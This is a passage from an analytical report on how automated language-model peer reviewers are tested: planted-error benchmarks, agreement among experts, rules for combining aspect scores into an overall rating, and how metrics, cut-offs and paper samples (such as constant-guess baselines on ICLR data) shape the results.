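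The AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. Their largest leads were for identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61) and suggesting better presentation (0.54). They did worse on the other three. Respondents thought they overemphasized minor issues more (by 0.38 points), contained more technical errors of their own (0.22) and gave more bad suggestions (0.11).

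The people who chose to answer may not be typical, and they could all see which review was the AI's. Authors also supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors resent human criticism more than reviewers do, the averages would favour the AI even if the reviews were equally good. Biswas and colleagues did find a larger gap between ratings of AI and human reviews among authors than among reviewers and chairs.

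Respondents saw the AI reviews as both useful and different from human ones. Among reviewers and chairs, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught.

### Planted errors

Surveys and expert ratings still depend on opinion. Testers can rely less on opinion by planting an error in a paper and checking whether the reviewer finds it, because they already know what the error is.

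Biswas and colleagues built such a test, called SPECS, from papers accepted at the previous year's AAAI conference. They had a language model edit each paper's source file to introduce one error, and kept the edit only if the paper still compiled. The AAAI reviewing system then reviewed the altered paper, and another model judged whether the review identified the planted error. For comparison, they had a model review the same papers with a single prompt.

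| Kind of error | Number planted | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

The full system works in stages, one for each kind of error. It can run code to check mathematics and search the web for earlier work, and it criticises its own draft before finishing. These extra steps clearly help, but the final review still missed more than a third of the errors, including some that the system had found earlier. The stage that looked for errors of significance caught 53% of them, but the final review mentioned only 45%.

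A planted-error test measures how many of the errors a reviewer finds, but not how many of its criticisms are wrong. A review that complained about every sentence would find most planted errors but be useless to the authors. SPECS also has no human baseline, so it doesn't show whether 64% is better or worse than a typical human reviewer would do. A language model chose the errors, so they may be easier for another language model to spot than the mistakes researchers make, such as designing an experiment that cannot answer its question.

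Testers have to compile their own list of faults that occur naturally. Loc, Viet and colleagues (2026) did this in *PRISM* for 600 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They pooled the flaws that human and AI reviewers had named, then used a language model to remove the invalid ones. Human reviewers had named 31% of the critical flaws on the resulting lists, while two older automated reviewers, DeepReview and CycleReviewer, had named 35% and 22%. None of the five systems tested matched the humans' balance across all the measures, which also included how well a review backed up its claims and how constructive it was.

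Kim and colleagues turned their ratings into a similar benchmark, which measures precision and recall. Precision is the share of a machine's criticisms that are correct, significant and well supported, and recall is the share of the humans' good criticisms that the machine also made. Jiang and Ng's system had a precision of 60% and a recall of 45%, although its scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as a second human's did. A test of scores could not have shown that 40% of its criticisms failed at least one of the three standards for precision. However, Kim and colleagues run a competing service, and a language model did the rating.

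These answer keys still have part of the problem that the critics wanted to avoid, because they leave out any flaw that every reviewer missed. In Kim's benchmark, a machine that finds something no human noticed can gain precision but not recall, so its recall still depends on agreement with the human reviewers.

### Experts disagree about reviews too

Defenders of scores have a strong objection to judging reviews instead of papers, which is that scientists disagree about reviews too. In the study by Kim and colleagues, a second scientist independently rated 908 of the criticisms. The two scientists agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct. But because they accepted most criticisms, they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28 for correctness and 0.12 for evidence.

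Kim and colleagues prefer another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided answers. It gives much higher agreement on correctness (0.82) and evidence (0.86). Agreement on significance is only 0.44, and the scientists chose the same level 59.9% of the time. The low agreement on significance matters because GPT-5.2's lead over the best human depends mostly on that criterion.

Random disagreement among the scientists would not create that lead, since it tends to average out over 82 papers, but a bias they share could. The prompt required the models to support every criticism with quotations and comments, which the human reviewers did not have to do. If scientists tend to find a criticism more significant when it has a lot of supporting detail, the models gain an advantage that adding more raters would not remove.

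Ryu and colleagues report better agreement. Three experts rated 226 criticisms of seven ICLR papers, and the researchers used the ratings to determine whether each criticism was both sound and substantive, meaning that it rested on correct premises and cast real doubt on a main claim. The experts' judgements correlated with each other at 0.597 on average, and with the language model GPT-5.4's judgements at 0.624.

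The agreement of 0.597 is well above the 0.327 between two reviewers' ratings of a paper at ICLR 2025. This suggests that experts agree more about whether a criticism holds than about how good a paper is, as critics of score-based tests would expect. But seven papers is a very small sample, and a set that mixes serious criticisms with obviously wrong ones will produce high agreement.

Ryu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.4 agrees with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. They used its labels for 23,215 criticisms to train and test PaperCritic, their automated reviewer. Developers apply the same standard when they compare a machine's scores with one human's, and it is just as easy to meet here. A rough calculation that is not in the paper, correcting for noise in the same way, puts GPT-5.4's correlation with the experts' shared judgement at 0.624/√0.597, or about 0.81,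 compared with 0.77 for one expert and 0.90 for the average of three. By this estimate, GPT-5.4 is about as good a judge as one expert and worse than three averaged together.

### A conference still has to decide

Even a perfect test of criticisms wouldn't determine which papers to accept, because almost every paper has faults and someone must still judge whether it is good enough despite them. Nature and its sister journals published all 82 papers in the study by Kim and colleagues, though each had about three human reviews, with nearly nine criticisms per review.

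Automated reviewers seem to be weakest at this kind of weighing. The most frequent complaint in the written comments on the AAAI-26 reviews was poor judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and impact. Kim's scientists likewise complained that the models demanded too much or treated normal practice as a fault. PaperCritic avoids the difficulty by assessing only whether a paper's claims are sound. Ryu and colleagues leave out how interesting and clear a paper is because they consider those questions more subjective, but conferences take both into account.

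King and Worthington don't claim to have solved this. The reviewers in rapidPeer are instructed not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal, and the study did not measure whether authors improved their papers after reading the reviews. Turner accepts that AI may now be better at helping authors, but argues that an accountable person should decide whether a sound paper is important enough to publish. King and Worthington suggest that journals could require authors to submit each paper with an AI review and a letter explaining any remaining disagreements.

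An editor at a small journal could read the criticisms and decide case by case. A conference with nearly 20,000 submissions also has to keep thousands of such decisions consistent, and ratings help it compare papers when no one person has read them all. If an automated reviewer's criticisms influence those decisions, testers need to know whether it gives serious faults more weight than trivial ones, which they can't learn by counting its correct criticisms.

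## Whether several aspects can be reduced to one number

A paper can be original but careless, and each reviewer has to combine these judgements into one overall rating. Two reviewers who see the same strengths and faults may still give different ratings, because one gives more weight to soundness and the other to originality. The philosopher Carole Lee named this problem commensuration bias in 2015. It complicates tests of automated reviewers, because a machine's overall score can differ from the panel's mean rating even when the machine rates every aspect of the paper the same as the panel does.

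### What the average hides

Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, agree on every aspect score for three papers, using ICLR's scale from 1 to 4. Ana doubles the soundness score to get her overall rating, and Ben doubles the contribution score.

| Paper | Soundness | Contribution | Ana's rating | Ben's rating | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
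| C | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

All three papers have a mean of 6, although A and B are opposites. The mean also hides that Ana and Ben agree about the papers and differ only over what a conference should publish. The 2014 calibration model would treat the gap between their ratings as personal opinion, just as it would if one of them had misread a proof.

A paper's mean then depends on who happens to review it. If half of all reviewers think like Ana and half like Ben, a random panel of four gives paper A a mean below 6 in 5 cases out of 16 and above 6 in another 5. Paper C always gets a 6. A very large panel would give A a mean close to 6, which reflects the community's average weighting, but four reviewers are a small sample.

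Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, estimated how much differences in the way reviewers weight aspects of a paper matter at ICLR 2026. They worked out how reviewers typically turn scores for soundness, presentation and contribution into an overall rating, then compared each review's rating with the typical rating for the same aspect scores. Contribution was by far the best predictor of the overall rating, though the other two aspects also mattered. Under a simplified model of how ICLR makes decisions, removing the differences in weighting would change nearly 16% of decisions.

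Some of those differences probably have other causes. With only four levels, a weak 3 and a strong 3 look the same, and an overall rating can reflect something the form has no aspect score for. But the 2026 ratings date from before the discussion, so they can't have changed while the aspect scores stayed the same, as often happened in 2025.

### Learning one rule from all the reviews

A conference can tell reviewers how to combine the aspects, as AAAI did in 2013, when its chairs wanted to favour "exciting but imperfect papers" over "safe but solid" ones. Reviewers scored eight aspects from 1 to 6. AAAI told them to give a "strong accept" to any paper with a 5 or 6 on at least one aspect and no 1s, but many ignored the instructions. Under this rule, a very clear paper that was below average in every other way could qualify.

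Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, who recount this episode, propose learning the rule from the reviews instead. They look for a single function f that turns aspect scores into an overall rating. They require only that f be monotonic, meaning that a paper with scores at least as high on every aspect never gets a lower rating. If reviewer i gives paper a the aspect scores xᵢₐ and the overall rating yᵢₐ, the best f is the one that minimises

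L(p,q) = ( Σᵢ ( Σₐ |yᵢₐ − f(xᵢₐ)|ᵖ )^(q/p) )^(1/q)

The inner sum combines the errors for one reviewer's papers, and the outer sum combines the reviewers' totals. Suppose f misses one reviewer's two ratings by 1 and 3 points. The reviewer's total is 4 with p = 1 and √(1 + 9) ≈ 3.2 with p = 2, where the larger miss accounts for most of the total. A higher q likewise gives more influence to the reviewers whose ratings f fits worst.

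Nobody knows the correct overall ratings, so Noothigattu and colleagues could not choose p and q by checking which values gave the most accurate results. They asked instead which values have three desirable properties when every reviewer rates every paper and all agree on the aspect scores:

- Consensus: if all reviewers give a paper the same overall rating, f gives it that rating too.
- Efficiency: if one paper's ratings, sorted from highest to lowest, are each at least as high as another's, f rates it at least as high.
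- Strategyproofness: reviewers can't bring the results closer to their own opinions by misreporting their overall ratings.

Only p = q = 1 has all three properties. In this setting it gives each paper the median of its overall ratings, or the lower of the two middle ratings if there is an even number of them. Suppose two reviewers rate a paper 1 and 0. With p = q = 2 the result is 0.5, and the reviewer who thinks the paper deserves a 1 can make the result 1 by reporting a 2. With p = q = 1 the result is 0 whether that reviewer reports a 1 or a 2.

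Efficiency can fail in a more surprising way, by ranking the paper with the better ratings second. Suppose three reviewers rate one paper 2, 0 and 0 and another 0, 1 and 0, and neither paper is at least as good as the other on every aspect. With p = 2 and q = 1, their combined scores are about 0.25 and 0.30, respectively.

Noothigattu and colleagues applied the method with p = q = 1 to 9,197 reviews of 2,380 papers from IJCAI 2017, another large AI conference. Reviewers scored five aspects and the overall rating from 1 to 10. Technical quality and significance had a strong and roughly linear influence on the overall rating. Writing and relevance mattered only when they were very good or very bad.

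They recalculated each review's rating with f, took the median for each paper, and selected as many papers as IJCAI had accepted. Their list overlapped with IJCAI's by 79.2%, so about 135 of the 649 accepted papers would have lost their places. This is only a loose measure of commensuration bias, because the method also replaces means with medians and IJCAI's decisions need not have followed the ratings. Changing p and q from 1 to 3 alters the selected list almost as much, leaving an overlap of only 82.1%.

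### Objections to the learned rule

Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2023), in *No Agreement Without Loss*, object that the median can ignore a clear preference. If four reviewers rate one paper 8, 8, 3 and 8 and another 8, 8, 9 and 8, both papers get an 8. With p = q = 2 the second paper would score higher, but reviewers could then gain by misreporting. More generally, they prove that a continuous method can't be strategyproof if it satisfies consensus and always rewards strictly better ratings.

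Barceló and colleagues' more damaging objection is to the assumption that all reviewers give a paper the same aspect scores. Under that assumption, the aspect scores have no effect on the method's output, so the theorem covers only that case. When the aspect scores differ, as they do at any real conference, all three properties fail as originally stated. Barceló and colleagues can make consensus and efficiency hold by rewording them to include aspect scores, but they can't do the same for strategyproofness.

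A tiny change in one aspect score can also make the learned rule's ratings jump. Suppose a reviewer gives a paper 2.9 for soundness and 8 overall, while others give a different paper 3.0 for soundness and 5 overall. A monotonic f can't rate the less sound paper higher, so it has to compromise between the 8 and the 5. If the reviewer raises the 2.9 to 3.1, the conflict disappears, so f can rate the first paper 8 and the ratings of both papers change.

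This problem is less serious when there are more reviews for each possible combination of aspect scores. IJCAI's five ten-point scales allow 100,000 combinations, far more than the 9,197 reviews, so a single review can change the rule considerably. ICLR's three four-point scales allow only 64. Its 76,139 reviews in 2026 average nearly 1,200 per combination, so one reviewer could hardly change the rule. AAAI's organisers used the method more cautiously in 2022, to identify reviews whose overall ratings were inconsistent with their aspect scores.

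Barceló and colleagues also sketch an alternative that fits a linear formula to each reviewer and then combines the formulas. This removes the jumps, but most reviewers provide too little data for it. With five aspects and a constant, each formula has six coefficients, and 40% of the IJCAI reviewers in the dataset had written fewer than six reviews. Kitch and Shah instead fit one monotonic function to all reviews and penalise departures from a straight line. The penalty depends on how well the function predicts reviews left out of the fit.

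### Whether separate questions get steadier answers

Combining aspect scores by a common rule can remove differences in how reviewers weight the aspects, but reviewers also disagree about how a paper rates on each aspect. Cortes and Lawrence checked how consistent the impact and confidence scores on the 2014 NeurIPS form were across the two committees. The last column is a new calculation using the Spearman–Brown formula, assuming three reviewers per committee.

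| Question | Correlation between committees | Implied correlation between two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Confidence | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Impact | 0.27 | 0.11 |

A confidence score is supposed to describe the reviewer, so it is odd that two separate committees agree on it at all. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which would make confidence partly a measure of clarity.

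The low figure for impact is partly due to its two-point scale. If reviewers chose each answer equally often, an underlying correlation of 0.17 would shrink to 0.11. The correlation of 0.161 between reviewers at the 2023 cognitive neuroscience conference is close to 0.17 and also comes from impact scores. Those reviewers scored clarity too, but Zahorodnii and colleagues don't report a correlation for it, so we can't tell from their data whether reviewers agree more about clarity than about impact.

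Reviewers may therefore agree less about impact than about overall quality, though the evidence comes from a two-point scale and a set of short abstracts. If the same is true of contribution scores at ICLR, the aspect that matters most to the overall rating is also one of the noisiest.

### Whether aspect scores follow the overall impression

All these methods assume that aspect scores are the reasons for an overall rating. But a reviewer might decide to reject a paper first and then lower its soundness score to match, which psychologists call a halo effect. This would make a learned rule look better than it is, because a reviewer who lowered every score together would seem to be weighting the aspects normally.

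The clearest evidence that an overall verdict can affect scores for separate qualities comes from people rating reviews. In an experiment at NeurIPS 2022, *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) found that authors scored reviews of their own papers 1.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the review recommended acceptance. They also gave those reviews about one point more, out of five, for understanding, coverage, substantiation and constructiveness. Authors have more at stake than reviewers, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary reviewing.

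Other evidence suggests that reviewers don't simply base aspect scores on their overall rating. In *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)* (2018), the correlation between soundness and the overall recommendation was only 0.01 at ACL 2017, a computational linguistics conference. A strong halo effect should have produced a much higher correlation. Further support comes from the ICLR 2025 reviewers who changed their overall ratings but not their aspect scores, although they may just have skipped the extra work.

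Automated reviewers could have the same problem. In the commercial system AIPR, Georgantas found an average correlation of 0.49 between four of the aspect scores, ranging from 0.30 for novelty and clarity to 0.73 for rigour and clarity. This could be a halo effect, in which the model's overall impression of a paper influences each score, or good papers could tend to be good in several ways. Georgantas suggests asking the model about each aspect independently. If the correlations then fell sharply, the original scores probably had a halo effect.

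### Two formulas for combining a machine's scores

AIPR's fixed formula gives very different weights to its five aspect scores, which run from 0 to 100:

overall = (4 × novelty + 2 × rigour + 4 × applicability + 1 × clarity + 0.5 × citations) / 11.5

Suppose one paper scores 60 for novelty and applicability and 80 for rigour and clarity, while another has these scores the other way round. Both get 100 for citations. AIPR's weights give them overall scores of 67 and 76, whereas equal weights would give both 76. AIPR's overall score therefore favours new and useful work over careful and clear work.

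The choice of weights made little difference to how well AIPR's overall score predicted acceptance across the 300 ICLR papers it scored. The AUC stayed at 0.82 with equal weights, and dropping any one aspect left it between 0.79 and 0.83. This is because papers that score well on one aspect tend to score well on the others. Novelty, which shares the highest weight, was the weakest predictor of acceptance on its own (0.72), and rigour, with half that weight, was the strongest (0.78). The weights can still affect a particular paper's rank, since the rank correlation between the original and equally weighted overall scores was 0.92. A technical fault set the citation score to 100 for every paper, so it could not distinguish between them.

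Jiang and Ng let human ratings determine the weights. Their linear regression found the constant and seven weights that best reproduced the human ratings of 150 papers:

overall = b₀ + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + … + b₇s₇

The s terms are the aspect scores. Jiang and Ng do not publish the weights, and even published weights might not reliably show what reviewers value. When aspects are closely related, regression can shift weight from one to another with little effect on the total. Kitch and Shah also prove that a linear model can reverse the true importance of two criteria if the real rule isn't linear and the data are unbalanced.

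Both systems let a strength make up for a weakness. A formula with equal weights gives the same total to a paper with scores of 4 and 1 and a paper with scores of 2 and 3, but a reviewer who judges papers by their weakest aspect would rate the first paper lower.

Fitting the weights to human ratings also limits what a later test against human ratings can show. Jiang and Ng tested their formula on papers they had not used to fit it, so it could not have succeeded by memorising ratings. But both sets of papers came from the same conference and year. If ICLR reviewers give too much credit for, say, a thorough discussion of earlier work, the fitted formula will too, and this will improve its test result. The match with a human reviewer therefore shows that the seven scores contain information about ICLR ratings, but not that the system independently arrived at the same standards for a good paper.

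Georgantas's result is less exposed to this problem, because AIPR's weights came from a separate set of manuscripts with no ICLR papers and stayed fixed throughout the study. Jiang and Ng could make their test more informative by trying the formula on papers from another conference and by also reporting the result with equal weights, which would show how much of the match depends on the fitting.

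A language model can also choose the overall rating itself, as most human reviewers do. Kitch and Shah compared the implicit rules two older models used to combine aspects into a rating with the rule human reviewers used. GPT-4o's rule was closer to the human one than Meta's Llama 3.1 70B's was, and GPT-4o applied its rule more consistently.

### An agreed rule instead of personal weights

Cortes and Lawrence propose that reviewers score clarity, rigour, significance and originality separately, and that the programme committee agree on how to combine the scores. In the example with Ana and Ben, every panel would then give paper A the same result. The conference would also have to state openly how much originality it would trade for rigour.

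Shah, Tabibian and colleagues (2017), in *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process*, describe how NeurIPS, then called NIPS, replaced its overall rating in 2016 with four scores from 1 to 5, for technical quality, novelty, potential impact and clarity. Pairs of area chairs weighed these scores and made the decisions, following guidelines but no fixed formula. The weighting therefore moved from more than 3,000 reviewers to 50 pairs of area chairs.

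Reviewers disagreed less in 2016 than in 2015, but the separate scores may not be the reason, because the organisers also changed the rating scale and recruited about 2,000 volunteer reviewers from among the authors. Reviewers still scored generously on the new form. They were supposed to reserve a 3 or higher for the top 30% of papers, yet nearly 60% of the scores were that high.

An agreed rule has a drawback that Cortes and Lawrence point out when they discuss consistency. If reviewers make mistakes, it may be better for the mistakes to vary, so that the same kind of paper isn't rejected every time. A rule that strongly favoured contribution would reject paper A every time it was submitted, while panels with mixed views would sometimes accept it. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest learning separate rules for groups such as theorists and applied researchers, which would reduce this risk.

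A reviewer who wanted a paper accepted could also get around the rule by raising the paper's aspect scores until the formula gave the desired result. The learned rule has the same weakness, because it uses each reviewer's aspect scores as given.

It is also uncertain how much more repeatable the common rule would make decisions. In Kitch and Shah's model, 16% of decisions would change, but a decision can change without becoming more repeatable. The best test would send the same papers to two panels and compare how well the panels' mean scores correlate with and without the rule. Neither the 2014 nor the 2021 NeurIPS experiment allows this comparison, because their review forms did not ask for scores on soundness, clarity or originality.

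For now, the proposal is more convincing as a way to record judgements than as a way to make decisions. With separate scores, a tester can compare a machine's soundness score with the panel's mean soundness score to see whether a gap in the overall ratings comes from reading the paper differently or from weighting the aspects differently. But each aspect needs its own noise ceiling, which for the 2014 impact score is √0.27, or about 0.52, compared with 0.74 for the overall rating.

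## How the metric, the threshold and the sample change the result

A test of an automated reviewer requires a metric for how closely its scores match the averaged peer-review scores, a score threshold for acceptance, and a sample of papers. The choice of each can make the same scores look impressive or useless.

### Why a constant guess can beat a human

Many testers compare the error of a machine's scores with that of a held-out reviewer. Suppose four reviewers give a paper 3, 5, 6 and 8. Comparing each score with the average of the other three gives differences of 3.33, 0.67, 0.67 and 3.33, or 2 points on average. A program that gives every paper a 5 would differ from those same four averages by a mean of only 0.67 points.

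The program does well on this paper because the paper is close to average. Across a whole conference, the program also misses the papers that are much better or worse than average, so the comparison depends on whether those misses add more error than the noise in a single reviewer's rating. If the variance of a single rating is 1, ICLR 2025's reliability of 0.327 for one reviewer means that real differences between papers account for 0.327 of the variance and noise for the other 0.673. The average of three other reviewers has a noise variance of 0.673/3 = 0.224, which neither the program nor a fourth reviewer can predict.

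The constant guess misses all the real differences, so its expected squared error is

0.327 + 0.224 = 0.551

An honest human reviewer captures the real differences but adds the noise in their own rating:

0.673 + 0.224 = 0.897

The constant guess therefore has a 39% lower squared error than the human. If the errors follow a bell curve, its absolute error is 22% lower. A constant guess beats a held-out human whenever the reliability of one reviewer is below 0.5, because a single rating contains more noise than information about the paper. All estimates for ICLR since 2018 are below 0.5.

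Human reviewers could also lower their error, without learning anything more about the paper, by moving their scores about two-thirds of the way toward the conference average. At a conference with an average of 5, a reviewer who thinks a paper deserves an 8 would report a 6.

| Score reported | Squared error, as a share of one rating's variance | In squared points at ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest human rating | 0.90 | 2.45 |
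| Conference average for every paper | 0.55 | 1.50 |
| Human rating pulled towards the average | 0.44 | 1.21 |
| Reviewers' shared judgement, known exactly | 0.22 | 0.61 |

The last column uses Huang and Zhou's standard deviation of 1.16 for ICLR 2025's mean ratings. A machine can therefore have a much lower error than a human reviewer just by predicting scores close to the average.

### CycleReviewer's lower error

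Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made an early claim of this kind in *CycleResearcher*. They trained CycleReviewer, a 123-billion-parameter language model, on the reviews of 4,189 ICLR 2024 papers. The model writes several simulated reviews of a paper, from the harshest to the most generous, and averages their scores. They report that its absolute error on 782 other papers from the same conference was 26.89% lower than that of individual human reviewers.

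| Compared with the mean of the other reviewers | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Individual human reviewer | 1.16 | 2.34 |
| CycleReviewer | 0.92 | 1.43 |
| GPT-4o | 2.24 | 6.61 |

The errors in the CycleReviewer paper's results table imply smaller reductions than its text reports. Absolute error falls by 21%, and squared error falls by 39% instead of 48.77%. If review scores are as reliable as ICLR 2025's, guessing the same score for every paper would achieve almost the same reductions, 22% and 39%. CycleReviewer's scores were also likely to stay near the average, since it learned the usual level of ICLR ratings in training and averages several simulated reviewers.

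ICLR 2024's reviewers may have agreed with each other somewhat more, which would make the constant guess less competitive. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.504 between a held-out reviewer and the mean of the other reviewers for 200 papers from that year. With three other reviewers, this implies a reliability of about 0.39 for one reviewer. A constant guess would then have a squared error of about 1.7 on CycleReviewer's test papers, so the model's 1.43 would be a modest improvement.

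CycleReviewer's accept-or-reject verdicts were right 74.2% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an individual human, so it did learn something about the papers. This accuracy is better evidence of skill than the lower error, but by this measure CycleReviewer was slightly behind the human instead of well ahead. Weng and colleagues warn that their measures capture the consistency of scores and miss much of what an expert review contains.

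Later tests used smaller versions of CycleReviewer. *ScholarPeer* (Goyal, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank correlation with human rankings of 0.28 for CycleReviewer and 0.43 for its own system, on 1,786 ICLR papers from 2020 to 2025. *DeepReview* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares CycleReviewer with its own trained model, DeepReviewer, and with general models given reviewing instructions from two other systems, The AI Scientist and AgentReview. The table shows some of *DeepReview*'s results for ICLR 2025. The result for the constant guess is an estimate based on the spread of all that year's mean ratings.

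| System | Squared error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepReviewer, 14 billion parameters | 1.34 | 0.40 |
| Constant guess | about 1.35 | none |
| AgentReview with DeepSeek-V3 | 2.00 | 0.12 |
| CycleReviewer, 70 billion parameters | 2.43 | 0.27 |
| The AI Scientist with OpenAI's o1 | 4.31 | 0.30 |
| The AI Scientist with DeepSeek-R1 | 4.77 | 0.32 |

DeepReviewer had the lowest error of the systems tested, but it was no better than a constant guess. Its rank correlation shows that it had still learned something about which papers reviewers prefer. Among the four systems below the constant guess, the larger a system's error, the better it ranked the papers. This isn't a general rule, since The AI Scientist with DeepSeek-V3 did badly on both measures (4.80 and 0.08). But a tester who looked only at error would prefer AgentReview with DeepSeek-V3 to The AI Scientist with DeepSeek-R1,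 even though the latter ranked papers far better.

### Claude's higher alignment in 2026

A constant guess could also have matched Claude Sonnet 4.6's alignment of 0.882 in *Style over Substance?*, which beat the held-out human's 0.835.

Besides AUC, on which Claude scored 0.71, the study used the Brier score to test whether the models can tell papers apart. It converted the models' scores into probabilities of acceptance and calculated the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection). A lower Brier score is better. Half of the 504 papers were accepted, so giving every paper a probability of 0.5 results in a score of 0.250. Claude scored 0.215, moderately better than this constant guess, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.238 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.243, which is barely better.

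### Scores at the wrong level

A machine that scores every paper too high can also have a large error even if it ranks the papers well. The squared error between a machine's scores and the mean ratings splits into parts:

squared error = (M − H)² + s² + t² − 2rst

Here M and s are the mean and standard deviation of the machine's scores across papers, H and t are the same for the mean human ratings, and r is the correlation between the scores and the ratings. The first term measures how far the machine's scores are above or below the human ratings on average, regardless of which papers the machine prefers. If the machine gives every paper a score of H, then M = H and s = 0, so only t² remains.

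*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 50 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers, using the versions that the reviewers had read. GPT-5's ratings averaged 6.8, compared with 4.3 for the human reviewers, but its scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the papers' mean human ratings. With only 50 papers, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.39 to 0.75.

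The published averages and spreads allow a rough calculation of GPT-5's mean squared error. Its average score is 2.5 points above the human average, which contributes 6.25 to the error. Variation in the difference between its scores and the human scores adds about 1.0, for a total of about 7.3. This is more than four times the error of about 1.6 from giving every paper the human average without reading it. Subtracting 2.5 from each of GPT-5's scores would reduce its error to about 1.0, clearly better than the constant guess, without changing how it ranks the papers.

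This correction can't help a model that doesn't rank papers usefully. Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL both gave the papers an average score of 7.9, with rank correlations of −0.02 and 0.09. Their scores were even more inflated than GPT-5's and contained almost no information about what the reviewers thought.

Automated reviewers often, but not always, give higher scores than human reviewers. In *Style over Substance?*, the average scores of six models on the same 504 papers ranged from 3.55 for GPT-5.5 to 8.02 for Qwen3 VL. The average human rating for those papers was probably about 4.4, judging by the ratings Fichtl and colleagues report for accepted and rejected papers. Claude's average was 4.68, while GPT-5.5's was almost a point below 4.4 and Gemini's was almost a point above. Claude's alignment score is therefore probably higher partly because its average is closer to the human average.

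The instructions may affect how high the scores are as much as the model does. When Huang and Zhou asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to rate papers based on the abstract, its scores were on average 2.13 points higher than those of human reviewers. Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues, in *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, gave the same model whole papers, told it to be rigorous and asked it to match the conference's acceptance rate. On 200 ICLR papers, its average score was 5.53, slightly below the human average of 5.70. The two studies used different papers, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

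### A fixed cut-off and a reset one

A machine's level matters most when someone uses its scores to make decisions. Huang and Zhou show this with 232 ICLR 2025 papers, which they had GPT-4o mini score in several ways. In direct rating, the model reads one title and abstract and gives a score from 1 to 10. In their Elo method, named after the chess rating system, it reads two abstracts at a time and picks the better paper. The winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by more if the result was unexpected.

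A paper counted as weak if its mean human rating was below 6, and the same cut-off was first used for the machine. The cut-off was then reset for each method so that the method rejected about the same share of papers as the human ratings did.

| 232 papers | Direct rating | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the mean rating | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| AUC | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Weak papers flagged, cut-off at 6 | 4.3% | 66.4% |
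| Cohen's kappa, cut-off at 6 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Cohen's kappa, cut-off reset | 0.34 | 0.23 |

The two methods rank papers about equally well, but with the cut-off at 6, direct rating misses almost all of the weak ones because it gives 97% of papers a score from 6 to 8. GPT-4o mini gave a 7 to a paper about visualising how a research field changes over time, which all three of its reviewers had given a 1.

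Once the cut-off is reset, direct rating leads to better decisions than Elo. Much of Elo's earlier advantage probably came from the way its ratings were converted. Elo ratings have no natural scale for papers, so Huang and Zhou rescaled them to run from 1 to 10, which put a typical paper near the middle.

On the same papers, averaging five direct ratings instead of using one raised the rank correlation from 0.40 to 0.48, but kappa at the fixed cut-off stayed at about 0.05. Averaging removed some of the random variation in the model's ratings but did not correct its tendency to rate papers too highly.

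Direct rating did much worse when Huang and Zhou repeated the test on all the scored ICLR 2025 papers. Among the 8,655 that authors had not withdrawn, it flagged only 0.5% of weak papers at a cut-off of 6. Raising the cut-off to 7.67 increased this to 66.9%, but their published figures imply that it also flagged about 56% of the papers that reviewers had rated 6 or higher. Kappa rose only from 0.004 to 0.112, so the model still wasn't good at identifying which papers to reject.

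A conference can't reset a cut-off in exactly this way, because it doesn't know the current year's ratings in advance. It could choose a cut-off using the previous year's papers, scored with the same model and instructions, if the mix of submissions has stayed similar. Coarse scores make choosing a cut-off harder. In the 232-paper sample, direct rating produced only five different scores, and 87 papers tied for the highest, so no cut-off could have selected only the top 20.

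### Why an even spread of papers makes the task easier

The drop from the small sample to the full conference has another cause, which is the spread of the papers' ratings. Huang and Zhou chose the 232 papers to cover the rating scale evenly, with 30 papers at each level from 2 to 8 and every paper they could find at 1, 9 and 10. Most conference submissions have ratings that are much closer together. At ICLR 2025, 61.4% of papers had a mean rating from 5 up to 7.

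| | Evenly spread sample | Whole conference |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of mean ratings | 2.16 | 1.16 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.951 | 0.815 |
| Rank correlation, direct rating | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Cohen's kappa, Elo, cut-off at 6 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The noise ceiling rises because the papers differ more while the reviewers remain equally noisy. Across the conference, mean ratings have a variance of 1.16² = 1.35. With a reliability of 0.663, about 0.45 of that is noise. In the evenly spread sample the total variance is 2.16² = 4.67, so the same noise is a much smaller share of it:

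√(1 − 0.45/4.67) = 0.95

This estimate of the ceiling is slightly too high, because choosing papers by their ratings also selects for luck. A paper with a mean of 9 probably had generous reviewers as well as real strengths. Correcting for this lowers the ceiling to about 0.93.

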